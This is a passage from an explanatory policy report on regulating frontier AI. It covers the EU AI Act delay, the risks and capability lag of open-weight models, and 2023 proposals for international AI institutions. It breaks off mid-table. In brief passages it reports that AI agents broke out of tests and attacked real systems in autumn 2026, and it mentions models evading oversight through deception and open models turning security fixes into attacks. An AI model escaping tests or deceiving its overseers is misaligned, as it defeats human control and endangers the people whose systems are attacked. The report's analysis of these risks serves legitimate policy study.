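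The capture argument is weak against the frontier laws passed so far. It is stronger against licences, or against general rules that cost small companies as much as large ones. A company's motives for supporting a rule also don't determine whether the rule is good. A duty to isolate models during dangerous tests would be worth having even if OpenAI supported it for selfish reasons.

### Can rules help innovation?

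Supporters of regulation often argue that it helps innovation. Customers may be more willing to use AI they trust, companies may invest more if they know what the law requires, and everyone is better off without expensive accidents. These claims are all plausible, but some have better evidence than others.

The evidence on trust comes mostly from opinion surveys. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. They suggest that well-designed policies could reassure those who are worried. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* cites a survey in which 59% of senior European executives were seriously concerned about the risks of adopting AI. But people can be worried about AI and still use it, and neither survey tested whether a law would change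 what people do. A study testing that would have to compare adoption in similar places with and without the rules.

The evidence on legal certainty is better, although it mainly shows the harm done by unclear rules. In the Commission's consultation on the AI Act, companies that develop AI most often named the lack of standards and guidance as an obstacle, followed by uncertainty about which rules applied to them. The Commission also surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered, 54% said they were already training their staff but had spent extra money on the duty to give staff "AI literacy" because they could not tell what it required. A clear rule would have cost them less, but they might have preferred no rule.

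For frontier developers, avoiding accidents is probably the most important of the three benefits. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to investigate and add safeguards, and it later delayed its largest planned training run. A rule on isolating models during tests might have prevented some of this for much less money. But this is one company's experience, and a rule would have helped only if it had covered the right weakness and OpenAI had followed it. Accidents also harm companies that had no part in them, such as Hugging Face, so a developer left to itself will tend to spend too little on prevention.

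### Europe's delay of its high-risk duties

In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act to reduce its cost. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

These duties depend on how people use a system, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The delay did not affect the separate duties for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, which had applied since August 2025, so it was not a retreat from frontier regulation. If anything, it supports the view that rules on AI generally cost more than rules aimed at frontier models.

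The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the means to comply. The European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for writing the technical standards, and many member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies could comply without standards but would have to work out for themselves what the law required.

The European Commission estimated the extra cost by asking the same volunteers how much more they would spend without standards. It calculated an average increase of 34%, or between €68 million and €204 million a year. That average appears to count the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise it to about 57%. The survey had only 44 responses, and judging by the percentages, as few as 15 companies may have answered this question. Postponing the duties may well have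 saved more than the Commission claimed, but nobody can say confidently how much.

The Commission estimated that its whole AI proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million. The largest part, up to €223 million, came from no longer requiring companies to ensure that their staff are AI literate, rather than from the delay. The Commission assumed that this duty cost up to €1,000 for each of roughly 223,000 companies. The duty applied however risky a company's use of AI was, so it burdened many businesses for little protection. Dropping it gives up much less protection than postponing the rules on AI in hiring or policing.

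People affected by high-risk systems bear the burden of the delay. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool in 2027 will lack protections the original timetable would have provided. The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, saying the changes were technical. It therefore had an estimate of what companies would save but none of the harm the delay might allow. Consumer groups and other critics objected. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the wider package deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", Euronews reported. Some groups also warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

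Reyna's complaint does not fit the high-risk delay very well, because small companies have the most trouble when standards are missing. It was reasonable to postpone duties that nobody had yet explained how to meet. The EU could have avoided much of the problem by finishing the standards before setting a date, or by starting with duties that need no technical standard, such as telling people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them.

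## How should the rules treat models whose weights are public?

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. This lets companies and universities build on a large model that they could not afford to train. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million, and most users could download them for free. People often call these models "open-source", although developers usually keep the training data private and sometimes restrict use.

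Frontier rules are hard to apply to open-weight models because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, add safeguards when someone finds a weakness, or withdraw the model. A company that has published the weights can do none of this for copies on other people's computers, and people can keep sharing those copies after it stops offering the download. Users can also remove the safeguards or train the model further, and criminals have no reason to obey a licence or install a safer version.

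### The debate in 2023

Participants at Bletchley debated open models without reaching agreement. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that publishing models had so far done more good than harm. But they expected that some models would soon be able to help people make weapons or attack vital infrastructure, and thought developers should not publish those, at least at first.

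The argument against publishing weights relies on a difference between models and ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, programmers can usually fix it and users can install the fix, so publication tends to help defenders more than attackers. Flaws in a model take more time and money to study and often have no simple fix, and a fix may never reach the products that other people have built on the model. Publishing one model can also expose others. Researchers had recently used open models to develop an attack that worked on closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But that example also supports openness, because outsiders found a weakness that the companies had missed or not fixed.

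More than 1,800 people took the other side by signing Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in October 2023. They included LeCun, Ng, the journalist Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. The signatories acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but argued that people can abuse closed ones too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

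The two groups' views were closer than that slogan suggests. The signatories disagreed among themselves about how to manage and release open models, and Mozilla told a US Senate forum the following month that binding rules should be part of the response. Seger and colleagues wanted to restrict publication only for the most capable models, and proposed keeping some of the benefits of open release in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access.

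Special access would help auditors more than ordinary users. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to anyone, and no company can change or withdraw the model it depends on. Scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model that its developer has retired. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that some of the institute's own safety research requires access to weights. The claim that scrutiny makes models safer is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, because finding a problem does not remove it from copies that people already have.

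### What does open release add?

Kapoor and his 24 co-authors, some of whom worked for companies that publish or host open models, proposed a test for settling such disputes. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. To estimate the marginal risk, an analyst should:

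- describe the threat and who would carry it out
- work out how large the risk is without open models
- identify the existing defences
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk
- consider how easily the defences could adapt
- state the assumptions and uncertainties

Six of the seven earlier studies they checked did not complete all these steps, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks.

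One example Kapoor and colleagues consider is the use of AI to find flaws in software. Attackers, from lone hackers to governments, already had automated tools for this. Defenders used similar tools to find and fix flaws first, and paid outsiders to report them. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically. They thought AI might even favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. They concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders kept access to the best tools and that better models did not greatly change the balance. But they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

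By 2026, open models had become much better at cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 of AISI's cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open models. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

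Defenders also benefited from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The marginal risk is probably higher than in early 2024, but AISI's simulations had no active defenders, so they don't measure how much more damage criminals do with open models.

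The answer also depends on what regulators compare each open model with. If they compare it only with the previous open model, each release may seem to add little, although together the releases add a lot. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes stricter checks the more capable a model is relative to the best closed models, with the most intensive testing for those that exceed them. Few open models would qualify for that testing, and a closed model with working safeguards does not give a criminal the same help as an open one without them. It would be better to compare an open model with what criminals can already obtain.

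Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not weigh the risks of publishing a model against the benefits, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How far behind are open models?

A regulator that keeps a dangerous closed model off the market protects the public only until an open model catches up. AISI and Epoch AI have both estimated how long this takes. The table also uses earlier and later estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

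| Source | Capability | Open models measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Estimate published in October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Most capable models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, estimate published in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

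Epoch's general estimate uses an index that combines many tests. On that index, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the lag for any single model is approximate.

AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks was narrowing, but the other estimates do not show a clear trend. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks when it was released, but well below the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

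A few months can make a large difference when capabilities are growing quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader could complete tasks only about 36% to 55% as long. If the lag stayed the same, an open model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would have appeared between August and November. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability. It also measured only cyber capabilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

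This leaves little time for a regulator who relies on controlling release. If closed models had to wait an average of 5.7 months for a licence, as The Future Society's assumptions imply, a foreign developer might publish a comparable open model before the regulator approved the closed one. Delaying closed models might also slow open ones, if the developers of open models train them on closed models' outputs.

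A national rule also has limited reach. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and an American licensing law could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing one. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud companies that host models might be one, but users can run small enough models without them. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

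### Exemptions in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 53, developers can skip the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Llama 2's licence would probably not qualify, because it excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

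The exemption ends once a model is classed as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. This makes sense, because a free licence does not make a model less dangerous. But some of the rules are hard to apply to open models. A developer can protect the weights from theft only until it publishes them. It may learn of an incident from the news, because it cannot see how people use the model. The European Commission can order a recall, but nobody can enforce it on every private computer that holds a copy.

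The compute threshold may also miss the leading open models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or about half the EU's threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored higher on Epoch's index than Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took more than five times as much compute to train. If these estimates are right, such models keep the exemption as long as their licences qualify and the Commission does not designate them. Newer open models may exceed the threshold.

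In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme that lets the government examine some models up to 30 days before release. In August the White House told companies that it would not test Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the programme also leaves out American open-weight models, though officials might review them later if their capabilities increased sharply. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models.

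There are reasonable arguments for exempting models whose weights are public. A voluntary American programme could not make Moonshot take part, and officials may learn less from testing a model that is months behind the ones they have already examined. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the main danger is to innovation and liberty if government favours closed models over open ones. An exemption does little harm when a model has no dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to defend when a model has them, because it gives the lightest treatment to models that nobody can withdraw and lets a company avoid the tests by publishing its weights.

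### Testing, staged release and preparation

Governments could instead apply the same duties to open and closed models before release, though developers of open models would find them harder to meet. The imagined developer whose model helps beginners grow a virus relied on the model's refusals, on monitoring and on keeping the weights secure. Publishing the weights would remove all of these protections, so the developer would have to show that the model adds little to what people can already do, even after someone modifies it. Seger and colleagues therefore want risk assessments to cover how others might alter a model.

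In the United States, a rule requiring permission to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

With staged release, a developer would first offer a model through its own servers, widen access as it learned more, and publish the weights only when this seemed safe enough. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes something similar. Leading companies would publish capable models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations, and in return antitrust law would let them cooperate on security. The think tank concedes that few models would be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Delaying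 publication also loses most of its value if another company publishes an equally capable model first.

Preparing defences helps even against models that a government cannot stop. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Governments could ask closed developers to give software companies, hospitals and power networks early access to their models so they can prepare.

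Four to seven months is a short time for that work. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies would therefore have to deliver fixes much faster. If they and other defenders succeed, the same model will add less risk, and a regulator can let developers publish it sooner.

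## Which international arrangements were proposed in 2023?

In 2023 governments, researchers and companies proposed international arrangements for frontier AI because a country that tests every model its own companies build can still be exposed to one published abroad. The proposals ranged from a panel of scientists that would write reports to a single laboratory for the whole world, with a ban on training comparable models anywhere else.

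### Four jobs for an international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four kinds of possible institution, grouped by the job each would do, and raised serious doubts about all four. Its eleven co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Institution | Job | Precedents | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
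| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement among experts about opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) | Little research to summarise; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they do | International bodies for aviation, nuclear energy and money laundering | Standards take too long to write; states may not join |
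| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and give poorer societies access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | It might spread dangerous capabilities; access alone may not help much |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computers and models they need for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access; the project may draw safety staff away from them |

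One institution could do several of these jobs. The Collaborative, for example, could offer its technology only to states that accept the Governance Organization's standards. The jobs differ most in how much power a government gives up. A scientific report requires giving up almost none, whereas inspections let foreigners into the country's companies. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive.

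### What governments put forward

Governments mostly chose less demanding arrangements. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes it as voluntary guidance for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Under one of the eleven guiding principles that came with it, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release, according to the National Law Review. G7 leaders planned to review both documents as the technology changed (G7, 2023).

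China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, a day after the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Parts of it would have suited the G7, such as testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control. But it also stressed national sovereignty, opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, and supported talks within the United Nations on an international body for AI. China and the G7 might have agreed more easily on what to test than on who should write the rules or whether one country may block chip sales to another.

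The countries at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, with Bengio as chair and a panel of government-nominated experts. The report would summarise existing research without recommending policies. Ho and colleagues had suggested that the commission they proposed should not recommend policies either, because governments are more likely to accept a scientific account that does not tell them what to do.

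The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also appointed an advisory body of 39 experts. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in December 2023 and listed seven functions for international governance, from regular scientific assessments to binding rules with a way to hold states to them. It did not yet recommend a particular institution.

None of these arrangements let anyone inspect a data centre or stop a release. Proposals for that came from researchers and companies.

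### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed enforcement scheme. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify countries that met them. Each country would still regulate its own companies. The scheme leaves out AI systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because Trager and his colleagues expected agreement on those to take much longer.

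To earn a certificate, a country would have to pass suitable laws and also show that it could enforce them. The standards might require it to license three things:

- frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^24 FLOP
- companies that train models above a set amount of compute
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips

The data-centre licence supports the other two, because operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies or for unlicensed projects. The example numbers are also reasonably consistent. At full speed, 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips would take a little over five weeks to perform 10^24 operations, so a model that needs a licence would be slow to train in a data centre too small to need one.

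Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

Sanctions often fail because each government would rather let others impose them. Trager and his co-authors therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would continue unless members acted to stop it.

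### One country outside the scheme

Suppose the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain have founded the organisation. A mid-sized country has stayed out. It has several AI companies and one large data centre, but no law on frontier models. The incentives that Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, describe would affect it roughly as follows:

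1. Its AI companies lose their customers in the member countries, however safe their products are, because the certificate depends on the country's laws.
2. Other exporters suffer too. A carmaker that designs parts with a locally trained model can no longer sell its cars to members. It can switch to a model from a certified country, which takes more business from the local AI companies, or press the government to join.
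3. Members stop selling advanced chips to the data centre, which gradually falls behind.
4. Every new member has to adopt the same restrictions, so the country has fewer and fewer places to trade.
5. The government gives in and passes a licensing law. If it lacks experts, it can ask the organisation to monitor its companies, although it would still have to impose any penalties itself.
6. The organisation certifies the country and trade resumes. The country must now restrict trade with everyone still outside, and if it stops enforcing its law, it loses the certificate.

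How well this works depends on the members' share of the market. A country has much less reason to join if its companies sell mostly at home, if it can make its own chips, or if another large economy has also stayed out. China comes closest to meeting the first two conditions. If China stayed out, the mid-sized country could sell to Chinese customers and buy Chinese chips. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, others might follow, and the scheme would shrink to a weaker version or collapse.

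The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car which model helped design it. The timber industry deals with a similar problem by tracking certified wood through every company that handles it, and Trager and colleagues mention techniques for labelling digital files in a comparable way. But a company in a member country can download an open-weight model from an uncertified country without buying or declaring anything. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The export restrictions look more practical, because chips are physical and come from few suppliers.

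The trade restrictions would probably be legal. World Trade Organization rules allow countries to restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, unless the restriction is disguised protectionism. A tribunal would consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much trade it restricts, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expected their scheme to pass this test if it reduced the risks, but that reduction would be difficult to prove before anyone had tried the scheme.

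Secrecy is another difficulty. The international organisation would not need access to the leading laboratories, because national regulators would deal with the companies, but it might need the laboratories' secrets to write good standards. For example, if one laboratory learned to train models with a tenth of the compute, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would become ten times too high. The laboratory's government might not want to explain why, in case rivals learned of the discovery. The government could recommend a lower threshold without giving reasons, or confide in a few trusted officials. Trager and colleagues think such procedures would help but not fully solve the problem.

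### An inspectorate for superintelligence

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023, six days after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not secretly using them to make weapons.

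The new authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed them. Altman and his co-authors hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this oversight feasible. Companies would first follow some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into law. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

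The proposal also called for the leading AI projects to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that many of the existing ones would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. Such a limit would need an agreed measure of capability, which the proposal did not provide.

The proposal exempted models below the threshold, including open-source ones, from licences and audits. Altman and his co-authors thought the risks of the systems of 2023 were similar to those of other internet technologies, so OpenAI's products at the time would have faced no new international rules. The exemption was consistent with the case for international inspection, which depended on dangers that the models of 2023 did not yet pose.

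Belfield later developed the idea into a proposal for an International AI Agency, which would set standards for safeguards, monitor and inspect frontier AI, and share its benefits. The agency would build on the work of national AI safety institutes, and governments might eventually let its auditors into their data centres.

### One laboratory for the world

Inspections would still leave several companies racing to build the same technology. To end that race, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI. The paper argued that testing a finished model would be too late, because a model's capabilities can improve rapidly during training.

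Member states would require cloud companies to block any training run outside the consortium that exceeded a compute limit. The suggested limit, 10^24 FLOP, was roughly a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the consortium could have trained a similar model in the same way. Members would also track AI chips and refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or did not comply. *Taking control* (2023) likewise combined the consortium with a global cap on compute.

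The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them easier to understand and to limit what they could do. It would build stronger models only after proving the current ones safe. If it could not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be narrow scientific tools, for example for medical research, which it could share with every member at little cost. Narrow AI outside the consortium, such as software for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, could continue as before.

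The laboratory would be among the most secure places on earth. Researchers would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the Soviet Union learned the secret from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

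The compute limit would also get harder to enforce. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, the chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, matching a model at the limit would cost about $7,000 four years later. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as methods improved, but governments would then have too many people to watch, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to licensing.

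Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for those chemicals. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet that safer AI designs can work, and that such designs may be less capable. A government that joined would therefore give up something valuable without knowing whether or when a replacement would come.

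To protect secrets, the proposal would let many countries join the ban but give only a few access to the most advanced research. The consortium might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups would, and the proposal mentions a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. It deliberately does not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. It suggests that the United States and a few other countries first ban large training runs at home and then turn those bans into a treaty.

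OpenAI opposed a halt. Altman and his co-authors thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

### How well do the comparisons hold?

Most of these proposals borrow from existing bodies, which have less power than people often assume. In each case, national governments do most or all of the enforcing.

| Body | What it can do | What governments can add | Where AI differs |
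|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (nuclear energy) | Inspect sites and refer violations to the UN Security Council | Sanctions or military action | People can copy a model but not uranium |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Audit how a state oversees aviation and publish the result | A ban on that state's airlines | An aircraft has to land somewhere; software crosses borders unseen |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF, money laundering) | Put a state on a public list | Extra checks or limits on its financial dealings | Most money passes through banks; a downloaded model needs no intermediary |
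| IPCC (climate science) | Summarise research | Whatever policies they choose | Research on frontier AI is thinner and dates faster |

Controlling large training runs resembles nuclear inspection in that both target big, expensive facilities that are hard to hide. The comparison fails once training is over, because the trained weights fit on ordinary storage devices.

The politics differ too. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare. An AI treaty on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, where most of the leading companies are. The nuclear powers also agree that no other country should get the bomb, while leading AI states are competing for the same technology. When the IAEA finds a violation, the case goes to the Security Council, where it can become slow and highly political.

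Watson argued in an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that the IAEA model had already failed. The agency has had serious failures, such as missing Iraq's secret nuclear sites, which were discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. It responded by accepting information from national intelligence services. Some states are also believed to have used the agency to learn nuclear secrets. This would be a bigger worry in AI, where knowing how a rival trains its models can be worth billions.

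Civil aviation is a more encouraging example, and the closest to Trager and colleagues' scheme. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but if American officials decide that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, they can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related policies. Governments can also act without waiting for ICAO. In 2015, Britain stopped all its flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai.

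Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when countries agreed to found ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this, so the figures do not show how much ICAO contributed. Aviation regulators can at least count crashes and correct their standards, but a regulator trying to prevent an AI catastrophe cannot wait for enough accidents to learn from.

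The Financial Action Task Force has no power to punish, so it relies on a public list of countries that fall short of its financial standards. Many states that are not full members adopt the standards because they consider this to be in their own interest. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Nobody knows whether money laundering fell as a result, because it is so hard to measure. An AI organisation could similarly certify countries for their laws while the models became more dangerous.

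Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do, and refuse those without a licence. Trager and colleagues' proposed licence for data centres is based on this idea.

The **Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)** is the model for a body that only advises. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on about 14,000 papers, and governments approved its summary line by line. Few papers on the risks of advanced AI existed in 2023. The IPCC also takes years over each assessment, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time. Ho and colleagues considered an AI commission worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that one with broad political representation could produce a consensus. They suggested that smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with AI development. The Bletchley report was closer to this approach, with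 one chair and no mandate to recommend policy.

### Sovereignty, poorer countries and speed

All the ambitious proposals ask governments to give up some control over a technology they consider vital to their economies and armed forces. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already faced this problem in arguing for an international AI organisation. It concluded that one that could make and enforce binding rules would suit AI best, but that states would not accept it at first. It therefore proposed starting with a forum for discussion and adding powers as support grew.

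Trager and colleagues respond by leaving lawmaking and enforcement to each country. States could set up the organisation without a treaty, since its standards would take effect through their own trade laws. This should reassure the founders, who would help write the standards, but it is less reassuring for the mid-sized country in the example, which could refuse only if it could withstand losing its customers and its supply of chips. China's objections to exclusive blocs and technological monopolies would apply to the scheme almost unchanged.

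Poorer countries also complained that AI could affect all of them but few had a say in its development. In 2023 the G7 wrote its code of conduct without them. Trager and colleagues wanted the new organisation to include developing countries on its board and offer them free or cheap help with monitoring. The aviation body has given similar help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, it helped to resolve a serious safety concern by providing trainers from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, and places on courses in France, Britain and Singapore.

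Countries with a seat on the board may still have unequal influence. The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues considered a similar rule for AI because the leading states might otherwise not join. But giving the United States and China more influence to attract them would leave other countries with less.

Ho and colleagues' Collaborative would spread the benefits of AI more directly. It could pool money from its members, negotiate lower prices with AI companies, and pay for systems that work in languages the companies neglect. But a village without reliable electricity, internet access or trained staff gains little from a cheaper model, and Ho and colleagues were unsure that the Collaborative would be a better use of money than other aid. A general-purpose model good enough to help a country's scientists may also help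 someone there build a weapon, so the Collaborative might have to exclude the states it trusted least.

The last common objection was that international bodies are slow. Ho and colleagues pointed out that a model at the frontier one year could be outdated and widely available the next, while countries often take years to agree on a standard. Trager and colleagues replied that governments can move fast when they want to. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month. Trager and colleagues proposed that a global summit set a six-month timetable for agreeing on the structure of the AI organisation, with the standards to follow.

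The aviation convention came into force only in 1947, which makes it a less impressive example than it sounds. Governments in 1944 also broadly agreed that they wanted safe international flights, while in 2023 they had not agreed on what frontier AI was or which risks mattered most. A small group of like-minded states could have moved faster, and both papers discuss starting that way, but Ho and colleagues warned that countries left out at first may be harder to recruit later. A group without China would have been the quickest to form, but it would have excluded the country whose companies went on to publish most of the capable open-weight models.

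## How far has international coordination got since 2023?

Governments have met regularly since Bletchley, but at first their statements shifted from frontier risk towards access to AI and economic growth. That changed in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real systems. About two dozen governments signed calls for common tests, shared incident reports or a new international body, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. No state has yet accepted a limit on its own AI development that another state could check.

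### The summits after Bletchley

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Besides the company commitments, it produced a ministerial statement that was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the statement, while China attended the summit but did not sign. The signatories described capabilities that could create severe risks, such as helping non-state groups obtain biological weapons or evading human oversight through deception. They also planned to work out shared risk thresholds before the following summit in France.

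The Paris summit of February 2025 adopted no thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the summit's statement was mostly about inclusion, sustainability and jobs. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

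India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 focused on development and wider access. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration, which was voluntary.

| Summit | Wording on risk | Major AI powers that did not sign |
|---|---|---|
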